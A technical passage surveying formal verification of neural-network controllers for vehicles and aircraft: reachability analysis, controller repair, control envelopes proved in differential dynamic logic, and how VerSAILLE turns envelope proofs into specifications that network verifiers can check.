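| Cruise control | Keep a safe distance when the car in front brakes | 1 m and 20 m for the two positions, 0.2 m/s for speeds | 0.1 s | 5 s |
| TORA, first controller | Keep an oscillating cart within limits | 0.1 in each of 4 variables | 1 s | 20 s |
| TORA, two other controllers | Reach a target region | 0.02 to 0.03 | 0.5 s | 5 s |
| Unicycle | Reach a target region | 0.05 in position, 0.01 in heading and speed | 0.2 s | 10 s |

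The unicycle proof, for example, starts from a square with sides of 0.05, about 10 units from the target. A proof for every place a vehicle might start would need many such starting sets or much larger ones.

The tools also differ slightly in the system they analyse. immrax assumes the network updates its action continuously, instead of holding each action until the next decision. Some tools replace the differential equation with steps of the form x + f(x)Δt. For the car with Δt = 0.5, this formula omits the term at²/2, which makes the gap wrong by 0.6 metres per round under full braking. A proof about the simplified steps does not automatically apply to the continuous motion.

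Akinwande and colleagues used such steps when they compared their program CLIPPER with five other tools on 12 instances from the 2025 edition. Four of the 12 requirements do not hold, so no sound tool can prove them. The next table shows how many seconds each tool took to prove the other eight; a dash means it found no proof.

| Instance | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach |
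|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | – |
| TORA, first controller | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | – |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | – |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | 2.4 |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 | – | – |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | – | – | – | – |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | – | – | – | – |

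No tool verified the docking manoeuvre, although it has only four state variables, so dimension alone does not explain the failures. The comparison also somewhat disadvantages CROWN-Reach and immrax, because its organisers had to modify both tools for discrete steps. The organisers note that results in continuous time may differ.

### Refining network and plant in one search

CLIPPER bounds the plant's equations with affine functions whose slopes are adjustable, like the bounds used for a ReLU neuron, and chains them with the network's bounds. By default it encloses the reachable states in a new box after every step, which is fast but discards how the state variables depend on each other and on the starting state. When that fails, it carries linear bounds through several steps back to the starting state. If the result is still inconclusive, it splits either a neuron or a state variable, whichever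 it estimates will improve the result more.

The state variable being split may belong to an intermediate step, which is not possible when a verifier checks a network alone. Akinwande and colleagues tested this on two benchmarks, with 96 pieces each. Allowing intermediate splits made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set, and took 15 to 25 per cent longer.

CLIPPER is much faster than earlier programs that also encode network and plant together. Two of these, which use mixed-integer linear programs, took 3,941 and 16,348 seconds for the unicycle. CLIPPER still reports its sets as boxes, which probably explains why CORA was faster on the unicycle and navigation tasks, where the set rotates as the vehicle turns. CORA found no proof for the larger attitude-control system, and rival developers attribute this to the computation its richer shapes require.

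### Working forwards and backwards

A program can also shorten the forward calculation by computing the last few steps backward from the target or the unsafe states, as Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) do in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*. The forward calculation runs from the starting states and still covers most of the horizon. To complete a proof that the system reaches the target, the states at the end of the forward calculation must all be among those found to lead there. For a proof of safety, they must include none of those found to lead to an unsafe state.

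The meaning of "fit" depends on the requirement, because a disturbance can send one state to several successors. Suppose x⁺ = 0.5x + e, with an unknown e between −0.1 and 0.1. A state is certain to enter [−1, 1] in one step if |x| ≤ 1.8, and it may enter if |x| ≤ 2.2. To prove that the loop reaches a target, the forward set must lie inside the set of states that are certain to reach it. The program may leave out some of these states but must not add others. To prove that the loop avoids danger, the forward set must miss every state that may lead there, so the program may include extra states but must not leave any out. The earlier forward sets must also avoid the danger.

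Whether FABRIC is faster than forward analysis depends on how hard the forward calculation is. Akinwande and colleagues trained three controllers of different sizes for each of three systems. On TORA, where forward analysis takes 2 to 3 seconds, FABRIC was about 3 to 5 times slower. On the unicycle with the largest network, forward analysis took 2,928 seconds. FABRIC took 385 seconds to prove that the vehicle reaches its target and 409 seconds to prove that it avoids danger, although it computed only 3 of the 50 steps backwards. On attitude control, FABRIC was about 1.7 times faster at proving that the system avoids danger but 1.2 to 1.5 times slower at proving that it reaches the target.

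The backward calculation for a target is slow because the program has to find a set and then certify it. It samples states, keeps those whose successors stay within the target, fits a box inside them and checks the box with a forward run. For five backward steps of attitude control, the fastest version took about an hour and a half. The horizon is still finite, since FABRIC divides a fixed number of steps between the forward and backward calculations.

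### Repairing a controller that fails

A failed analysis also indicates where the controller needs to change. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses this information to correct the controller with a procedure called ReachECO. The procedure applies to controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and choose one fixed action in each. The repaired controllers in the paper are trained circuits of logic tables, so the method does not carry over directly to an ordinary ReLU network.

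ReachECO computes reachable boxes forward until one leads to an unsafe state, then looks for another action in that box. If none helps, the mistake happened earlier, as with the car that starts to brake too late. The program then moves back one round and searches for an action that leaves a safe continuation. It repeats this until it finds one or reaches the starting set, in which case the repair fails. When the search shows that no available action avoids danger from certain states, the program adds them to a "losing set", which later rounds must also avoid. Since repairs for different boxes can require different actions in the same cell, a constraint solver chooses a combination that satisfies them all.

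On a car benchmark with obstacles, the original controller had no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs, but the analysis could not certify it. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds and obtained a proof for the repaired controller. It is unknown whether the original was unsafe. The simulations may have missed rare collisions, or the computed sets may have been too large to certify a safe controller.

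### When a computed set maps into itself

Reachability analysis can prove safety for unlimited time, although most published results cover only finite time. If the set computed for round k + 1 lies inside the set for round k, then the set for round k is invariant, even if it is larger than the true reachable set. If all motion up to round k + 1 also avoids the unsafe states, the system is safe for all time.

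In the halving example, a program that stores u as a function of x computes [−0.5, 0.5] from [−1, 1], and after one round has a guarantee with no time limit. Even the poor choice α = 0 suffices, because it maps [−1, 1] into itself. The program that treats x and u as independent computes [−1.5, 1.5] and never succeeds, however long it runs. For a guarantee with no time limit, the loop must contract the set of states at least as much as the enclosure errors expand it.

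Kresse and colleagues achieved this for cruise control behind a car moving at constant speed. They trained five controllers and started from boxes covering about 96 per cent of the safe states in which the follower is closing and the gap is below a chosen limit. After repair, the reachable set mapped into itself within 200 rounds in every run, which proves safety for a journey of any length under these assumptions. The result refutes the objection in principle, but the system has only two state variables and a simple plant, so it does not show that unbounded proofs are practical for a quadrotor.

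Set-invariance methods search for such a set directly. One approach guesses a candidate set and checks that one round from any state in it stays inside. Another starts with all states that are not themselves unsafe and repeatedly removes every state from which the next round can leave the set. When there is nothing left to remove, the remaining states form the largest invariant set for that controller. For a car that always brakes fully and closes at no more than 20 m/s, the process ends after at most eight half-second rounds, because the car stops closing within 4 seconds. For other systems the process may never end, and Kresse and colleagues note that for sufficiently general systems no algorithm can decide exactly which states are safe.

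### Why the edge of the safe region is difficult

Near the edge of the safe states, the loop shrinks errors little or not at all. For the car with B = 5, the safe states satisfy 10p − v² > 0, and full braking keeps 10p − v² constant. Any rounding in the wrong direction therefore reduces the safety margin, and the loop never restores it.

Suppose a program covers the safe region with squares measuring half a metre in p by half a metre per second in v, and keeps only those that lie entirely inside it. The square with p from 31 to 31.5 and v from −17.5 to −17 qualifies, since 10p − v² is 3.75 at its worst corner. After half a second of full braking, that corner has moved to p = 22.875 and v = −15, where the quantity is still 3.75. But the squares that contain this point extend down to p = 22.5, where the quantity is zero at v = −15, so the program has excluded them. It must therefore remove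 the first square, and then any square from which the car can enter it. The program loses a strip of safe states along the edge of the region, even though the car brakes perfectly throughout. Halving the side of the squares narrows the strip, but multiplies the number of grid cells by four with two state variables and by 64 with six.

The controller also has no choice at the edge of the safe region, because any action short of full braking leaves the region. In the cruise-control experiments of Kresse and colleagues, the repairs clustered at this edge even when ReachECO was given only collision as the unsafe condition and had to find the edge itself.

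Finding the losing states takes most of the running time. For gaps up to 30 metres, verification and repair took 163 seconds on average when the program did not record losing states, and 29 seconds when it recorded them as it ran. Computing an approximate losing set in advance cut the time to 11 seconds. Using the exact boundary, which follows from the braking formula, cut it to 3 seconds, because the program then had to look only one round ahead.

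## Control envelopes: the reusable part of a control proof

The exact boundary that cut ReachECO's running time to 3 seconds comes from a short braking calculation that doesn't involve a neural network. Proof reuse starts from calculations like this, but they are useful for a network only if they cover controllers their author never considered.

The earlier proof that full braking keeps the following car safe covers only one controller, because it relies on a = B at every moment. If a network coasts at a gap of 100 metres, the proof no longer applies, even though coasting there is harmless. A separate proof for the network would have to work through all its weights, and retraining would invalidate it.

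A control envelope avoids this problem because it permits a range of actions in each state, and its safety proof assumes only that the controller stays within that range. If a network always chooses a permitted action, the proof covers every trajectory that results.

Prebet and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately unrealistic car whose controller sets the velocity v directly, at least every T seconds, and must keep the position p above 0. The envelope permits every v with p + Tv > 0. For p = 10 and T = 0.5, that means any velocity above −20. Until the next decision, the car moves from p towards p + Tv, and since both are positive, it never reaches 0. The same argument then applies from the new position, so the proof covers all of the infinitely many controllers that stay within the envelope.

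### The system as a program

Differential dynamic logic (dL) expresses such arguments in a form that a computer can check. It describes controller and plant together as a hybrid program, built from a few kinds of step:

| Step | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x := e | Set x to the value of e |
| x := ∗ | Set x to any real number |
| ?Q | Continue only if Q is true |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | Let x follow the differential equation for any length of time during which Q stays true |
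| α ; β | Run α, then β |
| α ∪ β | Run either α or β |
| (α)∗ | Run α any number of times, including zero |

The arbitrary choice and the test together describe an envelope. In the example above, the controller is v := ∗ ; ?(p + Tv > 0), which means "pick any velocity that passes the test".

The formula [α] φ means that φ is true after every possible run of the program α. The safety statement for the following car is

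init → [(ctrl ; plant)∗] p > 0

The formula means that if the initial condition holds, the gap is positive after any number of rounds of control and motion. The plant is c := 0 ; (p′ = v, v′ = a, c′ = 1 & c ≤ T), where the clock c limits each round to T seconds. Because the motion may stop at any time before that, the formula also covers every instant between two decisions.

A failed test aborts the run, and the formula only covers runs that finish. An envelope whose tests no action can pass would therefore count as safe, because it has no finished runs that could violate the condition. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) rules this out by also requiring that at least one action is permitted in every state of the invariant.

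A safety proof for the envelope also covers any particular controller that refines the envelope. A program α refines a program β if β can reach every state that α can reach. Any property that holds after all runs of β therefore also holds after all runs of α. Teuber and colleagues apply this to a network by writing it as a hybrid program and showing that this program refines the envelope.

### The envelope for the following car

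Their envelope for cruise control gives the controller three options. The symbols are the same as before, where *a* is positive for braking, and *A* is the follower's maximum acceleration.

1. Brake fully (a = B). This is always permitted.
2. Coast (a = 0), if 2B(p + Tv) > v².
3. Choose any a between −A and B, if 2B(p + Tv + aT²/2) > (v + aT)² and at least one of the following holds: v + aT < 0, v > 0, or v² < 2ap.

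Anyone who copies the envelope from the paper has to correct a sign. The main text uses v′ = −a and always permits a = −B, but the conditions in the appendix are correct for v′ = a, where full braking is a = B. The paper's invariant is p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ v². The proof below again uses the strict form, 2Bp > v².

Let m = p − v²/(2B). This is the part of the gap that would be left if the follower braked fully until it stopped closing in. The invariant is m > 0, which implies p > 0. It remains to show that m stays positive throughout a round. Its rate of change is

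m′ = v − va/B = v(B − a)/B

Since a is at most B, the factor B − a is never negative. So m cannot increase while the gap closes, and it cannot decrease while the gap opens. Under full braking it is constant, which is why that option needs no condition. For other actions there are three cases:

- **The gap closes throughout the round.** The lowest m is at the end. After T seconds the gap is p + Tv + aT²/2 and its rate of change is v + aT, so the first inequality in option 3 states that m is still positive then. If the controller runs earlier, m is at least as large.
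- **The gap is opening at the start.** At first m does not fall. It can fall later if the follower speeds up enough to close in again. The lowest value is therefore at the start or the end, and both are positive.
- **The gap closes at first and then opens.** The lowest m is in the middle of the round, at the moment when v = 0. There m equals the gap, which is p − v²/(2a), and this is positive exactly when v² < 2ap.

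The extra clause is needed because of the last case. Take B = 5 and T = 0.5, and suppose the gap is 12 centimetres, the follower is closing at 1 m/s and the controller chooses a = 4. After half a second the gap is again 12 centimetres and is opening at 1 m/s, so 2Bp − v² is 0.2 at both ends of the round. But after a quarter of a second the gap is −0.5 centimetres, so the cars have touched. The clause rules out this action because v² = 1 is greater than 2ap = 0.96.

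If v = 0 at the start, any braking opens the gap and any acceleration closes it, so the same reasoning applies. If a = 0 as well, nothing moves. None of option 3's three alternatives holds in this case, which is the only reason coasting needs its own entry.

The envelope leaves a controller considerable freedom. For a follower closing at 20 m/s it permits the following actions:

| Gap (m) | Permitted a (m/s²) |
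|---|---|
| 41 | above 4.47, up to 5 |
| 45 | above 2.42, up to 5 |
| 50 | above 0, up to 5 |
| 55 | above −2.29, up to 5 |

At 45 metres the envelope therefore rejects a = 0, the action with which the two-neuron network caused its crash.

KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover for dL, can check this proof. The user supplies the invariant. Because the car's equations have a polynomial solution, showing that one round preserves the invariant reduces to arithmetic over the real numbers, which an algorithm can decide. A, B and T remain symbols, so a single proof covers all their positive values.

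### Published envelopes for trains, cars and aircraft

Train control has a close relative of this envelope. In a 2009 case study of the European Train Control System, Platzer and Quesel considered a train that must stop before a point e, beyond which there may be other trains. If p is the train's position and v its forward speed, the invariant is e − p > v²/(2B), and the train may accelerate at the rate A if

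e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)

The first two terms on the right are the distance the train covers before the next decision, and the last is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. At 40 m/s with B = 1, A = 0.5 and T = 1, braking takes 800 metres, and the train may accelerate only if it has more than about 860 metres left.

For highway driving, Prebet and colleagues verified a control envelope in KeYmaera X that drops the assumption that the other car is in front and moving at constant speed. The other car may be ahead or behind, and it may change its acceleration at any time, even between the controlled car's decisions. The controlled car's braking power may also vary, as long as it never falls below a stated minimum.

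The best-known aircraft example is ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration is developing. It advises pilots to climb or descend so that two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Jeannin and colleagues used dL to prove a theorem, published in full in 2017, that gives a geometric condition on each piece of advice. If the system only issues advice that meets the condition and the pilot follows it, the aircraft never come that close.

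A simplified calculation illustrates such a condition. Suppose both aircraft are in level flight at the same height, and the system advises one to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. If the pilot accelerates upwards at 8 ft/s², the aircraft reaches this rate after 3.1 seconds, having climbed 39 feet. The remaining 61 feet needed for 100 feet of vertical separation take another 2.4 seconds. The advice is therefore safe if the other aircraft stays level and takes more than about 5.6 seconds to come within 500 feet horizontally.

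According to Teuber and colleagues, the same work showed that the original proposal for ACAS X was unsafe. The theorem does not depend on how the system computes its advice, so it can also serve as a standard for neural networks that replace the system's tables.

### What a textbook formula leaves out

The stopping distance v²/(2B) assumes that the driver brakes immediately, so it does not yet give a control envelope. A controller that runs every T seconds may have to wait that long before braking. At 20 m/s, with B = 5 m/s² and T = 0.5 s, coasting is therefore safe only with more than 50 metres available, instead of 40.

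The proof needs bounds on any quantity that varies. If full braking yields anything between 4 and 5 m/s², the proof has to use 4, and the stopping distance from 20 m/s, excluding reaction time, is 50 metres instead of the 40 metres at 5 m/s². In the example where the controller sets the velocity, wind might change it by up to D metres per second in either direction. The envelope then becomes p + T(v − D) > 0, and with D = 2 the lowest permitted velocity at p = 10 rises from just above −20 to just above −18.

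The result also needs an explicit invariant, because a formula for a safe action is useless in a state where every action leads to a crash. Published rules often leave the invariant implicit.

Formulas can have hidden exceptions too. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?*, discuss a textbook exercise in which a point covers half its distance at speed v₀, then travels at v₁ for half of the remaining time and at v₂ for the other half. The textbook gives the mean speed as 2v₀(v₁ + v₂)/(2v₀ + v₁ + v₂). When they wrote the problem in differential game logic, an extension of dL to two opposing players, they found that the formula holds only if the distance is not zero and both v₀ and v₁ + v₂ are positive. If v₂ = −v₁, for instance, the point returns to the halfway mark and never finishes. Human readers assume such conditions without noticing,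 but the statement can't be proved until someone writes them down.

### Computing an envelope from a sketch

CESAR, the program Kabra and colleagues presented in 2023, finds the conditions automatically. An engineer supplies the equations of motion, the safety requirement and a list of possible actions, such as "accelerate at A" and "brake at B". CESAR fills in the invariant and each action's condition.

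CESAR treats the problem as a game between two players. The controller chooses the actions and tries to stay safe, while its opponent decides how long each round lasts, up to T seconds, and tries to cause an accident. The largest possible invariant is the set of states from which the controller can stay safe for ever, but CESAR cannot compute this set directly because the game has no fixed number of rounds. It first solves an easier game in which the controller picks one action and keeps it for ever. For the train, braking for ever gives the invariant e − p > v²/(2B). CESAR then permits an action if the train is certain to stay within this invariant for up to T seconds, which gives the acceleration condition above.

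For some systems, one permanent action is too restrictive. Suppose a robot can move only left or down, at speed V, in a corridor of width 2R that runs left to a corner and then down without end. Moving down forever is safe only in the vertical part. If the controller may switch once, the horizontal part is also safe, because the robot can move left and then turn down at the corner. This works only if VT < 2R, because otherwise the robot may pass the opening between two decisions. Allowing more switches does not make any more of the corridor safe.

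On eight benchmarks, CESAR took between 14 and 49 seconds, and KeYmaera X confirmed all eight results. For six of them, the developers also showed that no envelope for the given actions is more permissive. The other two, a parachute and a steering robot, have equations that CESAR can handle only approximately. The main obstacle to larger problems is eliminating quantifiers from formulas over the real numbers, because the running time grows doubly exponentially in the worst case.

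A short list of actions does not suit a network that can return any number in a range. In *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025) extend the method to games in which the controller can choose from a continuous range and the environment can choose disturbances as well as delays. They prove that a most permissive envelope always exists. Checking an action against it can take a lot of computation, so their algorithm looks for envelopes whose conditions a computer can evaluate quickly.

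### Proofs written with language models

KeYmaera X can do many routine steps automatically, but difficult proofs have needed an expert to choose invariants and proof rules. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) gave this task to GPT-5. The model writes a proof script and KeYmaera X runs it. If the script fails, the model summarises what went wrong and writes another. The model's mistakes waste time and money but do not produce false theorems, because the prover checks every step.

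One of the five test problems concerns a forest with x prey and y predators, whose numbers follow

x′ = ax − bxy and y′ = dxy − gy

A forest department can release animals of either kind, but it does not know when it can next do so. It must keep both populations above given minimums forever. GPT-5 found a 49-line proof based on the equilibrium x = g/d, y = a/b, where both rates of change are zero. If the department brings the populations to these values, they stay there however long the wait. The equilibrium has the same role here as full braking, which keeps m constant, has for the car.

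The prover's existing automation solved none of the five problems. GPT-5 solved two when it received the full record of its failed attempts, and all five when it received summaries instead. The model calls cost between 6 and 16 dollars per problem. For a reactor cooling system, four parallel runs produced a proof within 47 minutes, while a human expert had reportedly needed three days. When GPT-5 also had to find the envelope, it solved four problems for 0.70 to 5.50 dollars each, but used up its 10-dollar budget on the cooling system without solving it. Since the developers chose the five problems, the success rate on other systems could be quite different.

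Language models can also write the formal description of the plant, but errors there are harder to detect. In the 2025 experiments with textbook exercises, OpenAI's o3 produced an acceptable model for 14 of 20 problems, counting the best of five attempts. For the other six, the best attempts may have been correct, but the checking program could not handle them. Kabra and colleagues describe a plausible but wrong model of the mean-speed exercise, in which every phase of the motion could last zero seconds, so any mean speed counted as correct. The checking program detected this error by comparing the model with the textbook's answer. A new machine has no textbook answer to compare with, and a prover will accept a valid proof even if the equations describe the machine incorrectly.

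### Envelopes that are too narrow

A safe envelope can still be of little use. For closing speeds up to 20 m/s, with B = 5 and T = 0.5, the rule "brake fully at gaps of 50 metres or less, and never speed up" is safe, because a car that coasts from above 50 metres still has more than 40 metres left at the next decision. But this rule rejects the two-neuron network even when the network drives well. For example, the network drives well from a gap of 30 metres at a closing speed of 10 m/s, and the envelope with three options permits all its actions, but the simple rule forbids the first, which is to coast. A rejected action may therefore be safe but not covered by the proof.

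For this reason, Prebet and colleagues recommend making envelopes as general as possible. The three-option envelope could be more general. If a faster car cuts in 3 metres ahead and pulls away at 10 m/s, then 2Bp = 30 and v² = 100, so the state lies outside the invariant even though the gap is growing. A larger invariant, "p > 0, and either v ≥ 0 or 2Bp > v²", would include this state, but the conditions for the actions would need another case distinction. More general envelopes usually have longer formulas, which are harder to prove and to check on a network.

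Cautious parameter values also narrow an envelope. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, T = 0.5 rules out coasting at any gap up to 50 metres. If the controller actually runs every 0.1 seconds, coasting is safe above 42 metres. Because the proof treats T as a symbol, an engineer can insert the new value without redoing the proof.

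## Turning the proof into a specification for the network

A proved envelope is a program that contains arbitrary choices and tests, whereas a network verifier expects a formula over the network's inputs and outputs. VerSAILLE, the method of Teuber and colleagues, gets from one to the other as follows:

1. Take an envelope with a safety proof, and the invariant from that proof.
2. Turn the envelope's control program into a controller monitor, a formula over the current state and the chosen action that is true when the envelope permits the action.
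3. Ask a network verifier for a state inside the invariant in which the network's action makes the monitor false.

If no such state exists, the envelope's guarantee, which has no time limit, also holds for the network.

### Deriving the controller monitor

An algorithm called ModelPlex, which is part of the theorem prover KeYmaera X, derives the monitor. It writes x for the value of a variable before the controller acts and x⁺ for the value afterwards, and starts from the formula

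⟨ctrl⟩ (x = x⁺)

The angle brackets in ⟨α⟩ φ mean that φ is true after at least one run of α, whereas the square brackets in [α] φ mean that φ is true after every run. The formula is therefore true exactly when some run of the control program turns the old values into the new ones, as Mitsch and Platzer (2018) recall in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*.

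This formula still contains a program, which ModelPlex removes piece by piece:

| Program | ⟨program⟩ P is equivalent to |
|---|---|
| x := e | P with e in place of x |
| x := ∗ | P for some value of x |
| ?Q | Q and P |
| α ; β | ⟨α⟩ (⟨β⟩ P) |
| α ∪ β | ⟨α⟩ P or ⟨β⟩ P |

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) lists the matching rules for square brackets. The two kinds of rule are interchangeable because "some run ends in P" means the same as "not every run ends outside P".

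The car whose controller sets the velocity directly makes a short example. Its envelope is v := ∗ ; ?(p + Tv > 0), so ModelPlex starts from

⟨v := ∗ ; ?(p + Tv > 0)⟩ (p = p⁺ and v = v⁺)

The rules turn this into "for some v, p + Tv > 0 and p = p⁺ and v = v⁺". The only v that can satisfy the last equation is v⁺ itself, which leaves

p + Tv⁺ > 0 and p⁺ = p

The second condition means that the controller may not change the position by itself. A network that only returns a velocity cannot violate it.

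The envelope for the following car has three options, so its monitor has three cases. As before, a positive a means braking, and A is the follower's maximum acceleration. A new action a⁺ passes if at least one of these is true:

- a⁺ = B
- a⁺ = 0 and 2B(p + Tv) > v²
- −A ≤ a⁺ ≤ B and 2B(p + Tv + a⁺T²/2) > (v + a⁺T)², and in addition v + a⁺T < 0 or v > 0 or v² < 2a⁺p

This resembles the envelope, but it contains no program and no arbitrary choice, so a computer can evaluate it by inserting numbers. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study of a safety model for self-driving cars, contrasts this approach, in which a theorem prover does the heavy computation in advance, with reachability analysis at run time.

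A monitor may be stricter than the envelope but never more permissive. Teuber and colleagues call a monitor correct if, whenever it is true, the control program has a run with that result, but they do not require the converse. For example, Platzer's monitor for a bouncing ball accepts an unchanged velocity only at heights above 0, although the program allows it at any height other than 0. The difference is harmless because the ball is never below the ground.

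*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a controller monitor as a function that takes a state and an action and returns true or false. The monitor was originally meant to check actions one at a time while a machine runs. VerSAILLE uses the same formula to check all states at once, before the machine runs.

### One state of the following car

Take B = 5 and T = 0.5, and suppose that the gap is 55 metres and the follower is closing at 20 m/s. The state lies inside the invariant, since 2Bp = 550 and v² = 400. If the network chooses a, then half a second later the gap is 45 + 0.125a and its rate of change is −20 + 0.5a. The monitor's third case requires

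10(45 + 0.125a) > (−20 + 0.5a)²

which simplifies to a² − 85a − 200 < 0. The permitted actions are therefore those above about −2.29, up to the limit of 5.

| Action a (m/s²) | Gap after 0.5 s (m) | v after 0.5 s (m/s) | Gap that full braking then needs (m) | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 44.75 | −21 | 44.1 | true |
| −3 | 44.625 | −21.5 | 46.2 | false |

If the follower speeds up at 2 m/s², it has 65 centimetres to spare. At 3 m/s² it ends up 1.6 metres short, and no later action can prevent the crash.

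This checks one state. To check the whole network, the verifier has to search all states for a pair (p, v) with p > 0 and 10p > v² at which the network's action fails all three cases. The two-neuron network from the earlier examples has such states. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, it violates the monitor at every gap above 40 metres and up to 50, because it brakes too weakly up to 45 metres and coasts beyond that.

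### A whole network checked by hand

The velocity-controlled car is simple enough to check a complete network without a computer. Its invariant is p > 0, so Prebet and colleagues obtain the specification

if p > 0, then p + Tv⁺ > 0

Let T = 0.5, and consider a network with one neuron, v⁺ = −ReLU(p), where ReLU(p) = max(0, p). For every p above 0 the neuron is active, so v⁺ = −p and

p + 0.5v⁺ = p − 0.5p = 0.5p

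This is positive for every positive p, so the network passes. If the controller waits the full half second each time, the car moves from 10 metres to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, and keeps approaching 0 without reaching it.

With v⁺ = −3·ReLU(p), the same calculation gives p − 1.5p = −0.5p, which is negative for every positive p. From 10 metres this network sets a velocity of −30 m/s, and the car reaches 0 after a third of a second. In general, v⁺ = −k·ReLU(p) passes exactly when kT is less than 1.

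The specification needs the invariant. At p = −1, the network that passed returns v⁺ = 0, so p + 0.5v⁺ = −1, which violates the monitor. The car never reaches p = −1, so this violation is harmless, but without the condition p > 0 the check would reject a safe network because of it.

Here both the invariant and the monitor are linear, so most network verifiers could answer the query. The query for the car-following example needs special methods because it contains products such as v² and a more complicated mixture of "and" and "or".

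### The theorem

The general result has the following form. Suppose that someone has proved

init → [(ctrl ; plant)∗] safe

and let inv be an invariant from that proof and mon a correct monitor for ctrl. If a sound verifier reports that no input satisfies inv while the network's output violates mon, then

init → [(network ; plant)∗] safe

is also true. The plant and the safety condition are the same in both formulas, and only the controller differs.

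The verifier has to be sound but need not be complete. The theorem applies to a broad class of feed-forward networks, which Teuber and colleagues call piecewise Noetherian. Their activation functions consist of pieces whose derivatives are polynomials in the pieces themselves or in related functions. The sigmoid σ qualifies because σ′ = σ(1 − σ), and so do ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent. If all pieces are polynomials, as in a ReLU network, an algorithm can in principle always decide the query.

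The invariant can be replaced by any formula that is true in every state the envelope's loop can reach from the permitted starts. A looser formula keeps the theorem valid, but the network then has to behave well in more states.

### The network's mirror inside the logic

In the second formula, "network" stands for a hybrid program, but a trained network is a file of weights. The formula has no meaning in dL without a program that behaves like the network. Teuber and colleagues call such a program the network's nondeterministic mirror.

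They first describe the network by a formula κ that is true exactly when x⁺ is the network's output for the current state. For v⁺ = −ReLU(p) it is

(p ≥ 0 and v⁺ = −p) or (p < 0 and v⁺ = 0)

A larger network needs extra variables for its hidden neurons, with "for some value" in front of each. The mirror then guesses an output, tests the guess and adopts it:

v⁺ := ∗ ; ?κ ; v := v⁺

The program is nondeterministic only in form, because just one guess passes the test for each state. This form lets a formula describe a network of any depth with any activation functions from the class above.

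If κ were false for every output in some state, the mirror would have no runs from that state and would count as safe, as would an envelope that permits no action. The definition therefore requires that, for every input, κ be true for at least one output. A real network meets this requirement because it always returns an output.

The mirror matters for the theorem's meaning and proof, but nobody has to load it into KeYmaera X, which could not handle thousands of weights. The verifier examines the network itself, and the mirror ensures that the verifier's result is also a statement in dL.

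### The induction

The proof shows that the state lies inside the invariant before every round, however many rounds there are:

1. The permitted starting states lie inside the invariant. This is part of the envelope's proof.
2. Suppose that the state lies inside the invariant when the network is about to act. The verifier found no violation there, so the network's action makes the monitor true.
3. Because the monitor is correct, the envelope's control program has a run that chooses the same action in the same state.
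4. The plant is the same in both loops, so any motion that can follow the network's action can also follow the envelope's.
5. The envelope's proof shows that all such motion stays inside the invariant until the next decision. The next round therefore also starts inside it.

No state in the invariant is unsafe, so the system is safe at every instant. The network appears only in step 2, and everything else comes from the existing proof.

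The verifier checks the network only inside the invariant, which is sufficient because a network that passes the check keeps the car there. This reasoning is inductive rather than circular, because the first state is inside the invariant whatever the network does, and each permitted action keeps the car inside until the network acts again.

### Networks that choose among fixed commands

Many controllers return something other than an acceleration. The highway network of Prebet and colleagues returns three scores, y₁, y₂ and y₃, and the software around it brakes, idles or accelerates depending on which is largest. In a tie, the software chooses the command with the lower speed. The original envelope contains no scores, so its monitor does not apply directly to this network.

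Prebet and colleagues therefore wrote a second control program. It sets the three scores to arbitrary numbers, sets the acceleration according to the largest one, and continues only if the envelope permits that acceleration. They proved in KeYmaera X that the loop with this program refines the original loop, apart from the scores, which the original does not have. The safety proof therefore also applies to the new loop, and ModelPlex can derive a monitor that includes the scores.

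For the following car, suppose that the three commands are a = 5, a = 0 and a = −2. With B = 5 and T = 0.5, the monitor becomes:

| Largest score | Command | Condition | Gaps that satisfy it at v = −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | brake, a = 5 | none | all |
| y₂ | idle, a = 0 | 10(p + 0.5v) > v² | above 50 m |
| y₃ | accelerate, a = −2 | 10(p + 0.5v − 0.25) > (v − 1)² | above 54.35 m |

At 52 metres, a network that outputs the scores 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 idles and passes, while one that outputs 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 accelerates and fails. Only the order of the scores matters, so the formula just compares the network's outputs with each other, and its squared terms contain only the network's inputs.

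The highway monitor also contains clocks and accelerations that are not inputs to the network, so in principle the check would have to cover all their possible values. Prebet and colleagues removed these variables by assuming that the surrounding software resets the clock and translates the scores into the right acceleration. They proved in KeYmaera X that the shorter formula is equivalent to the full one under these and a few other assumptions.

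The assumption about translation can fail. In the simulator configuration for the highway study's original networks, the "brake" command only lowered a reference speed, which a simple controller then tried to reach. When the car was travelling at 10 m/s with a reference speed of 20 m/s, the command lowered the reference to 15 m/s, so the car sped up. Prebet and colleagues had to train a new network with a setting that controls acceleration directly, because their proof does not cover a brake command that accelerates the car.

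### What a failed check means

The theorem guarantees that a network that passes is safe, but one that fails may or may not be dangerous. A violation means only that the network's action leaves the envelope in at least one state inside the invariant.

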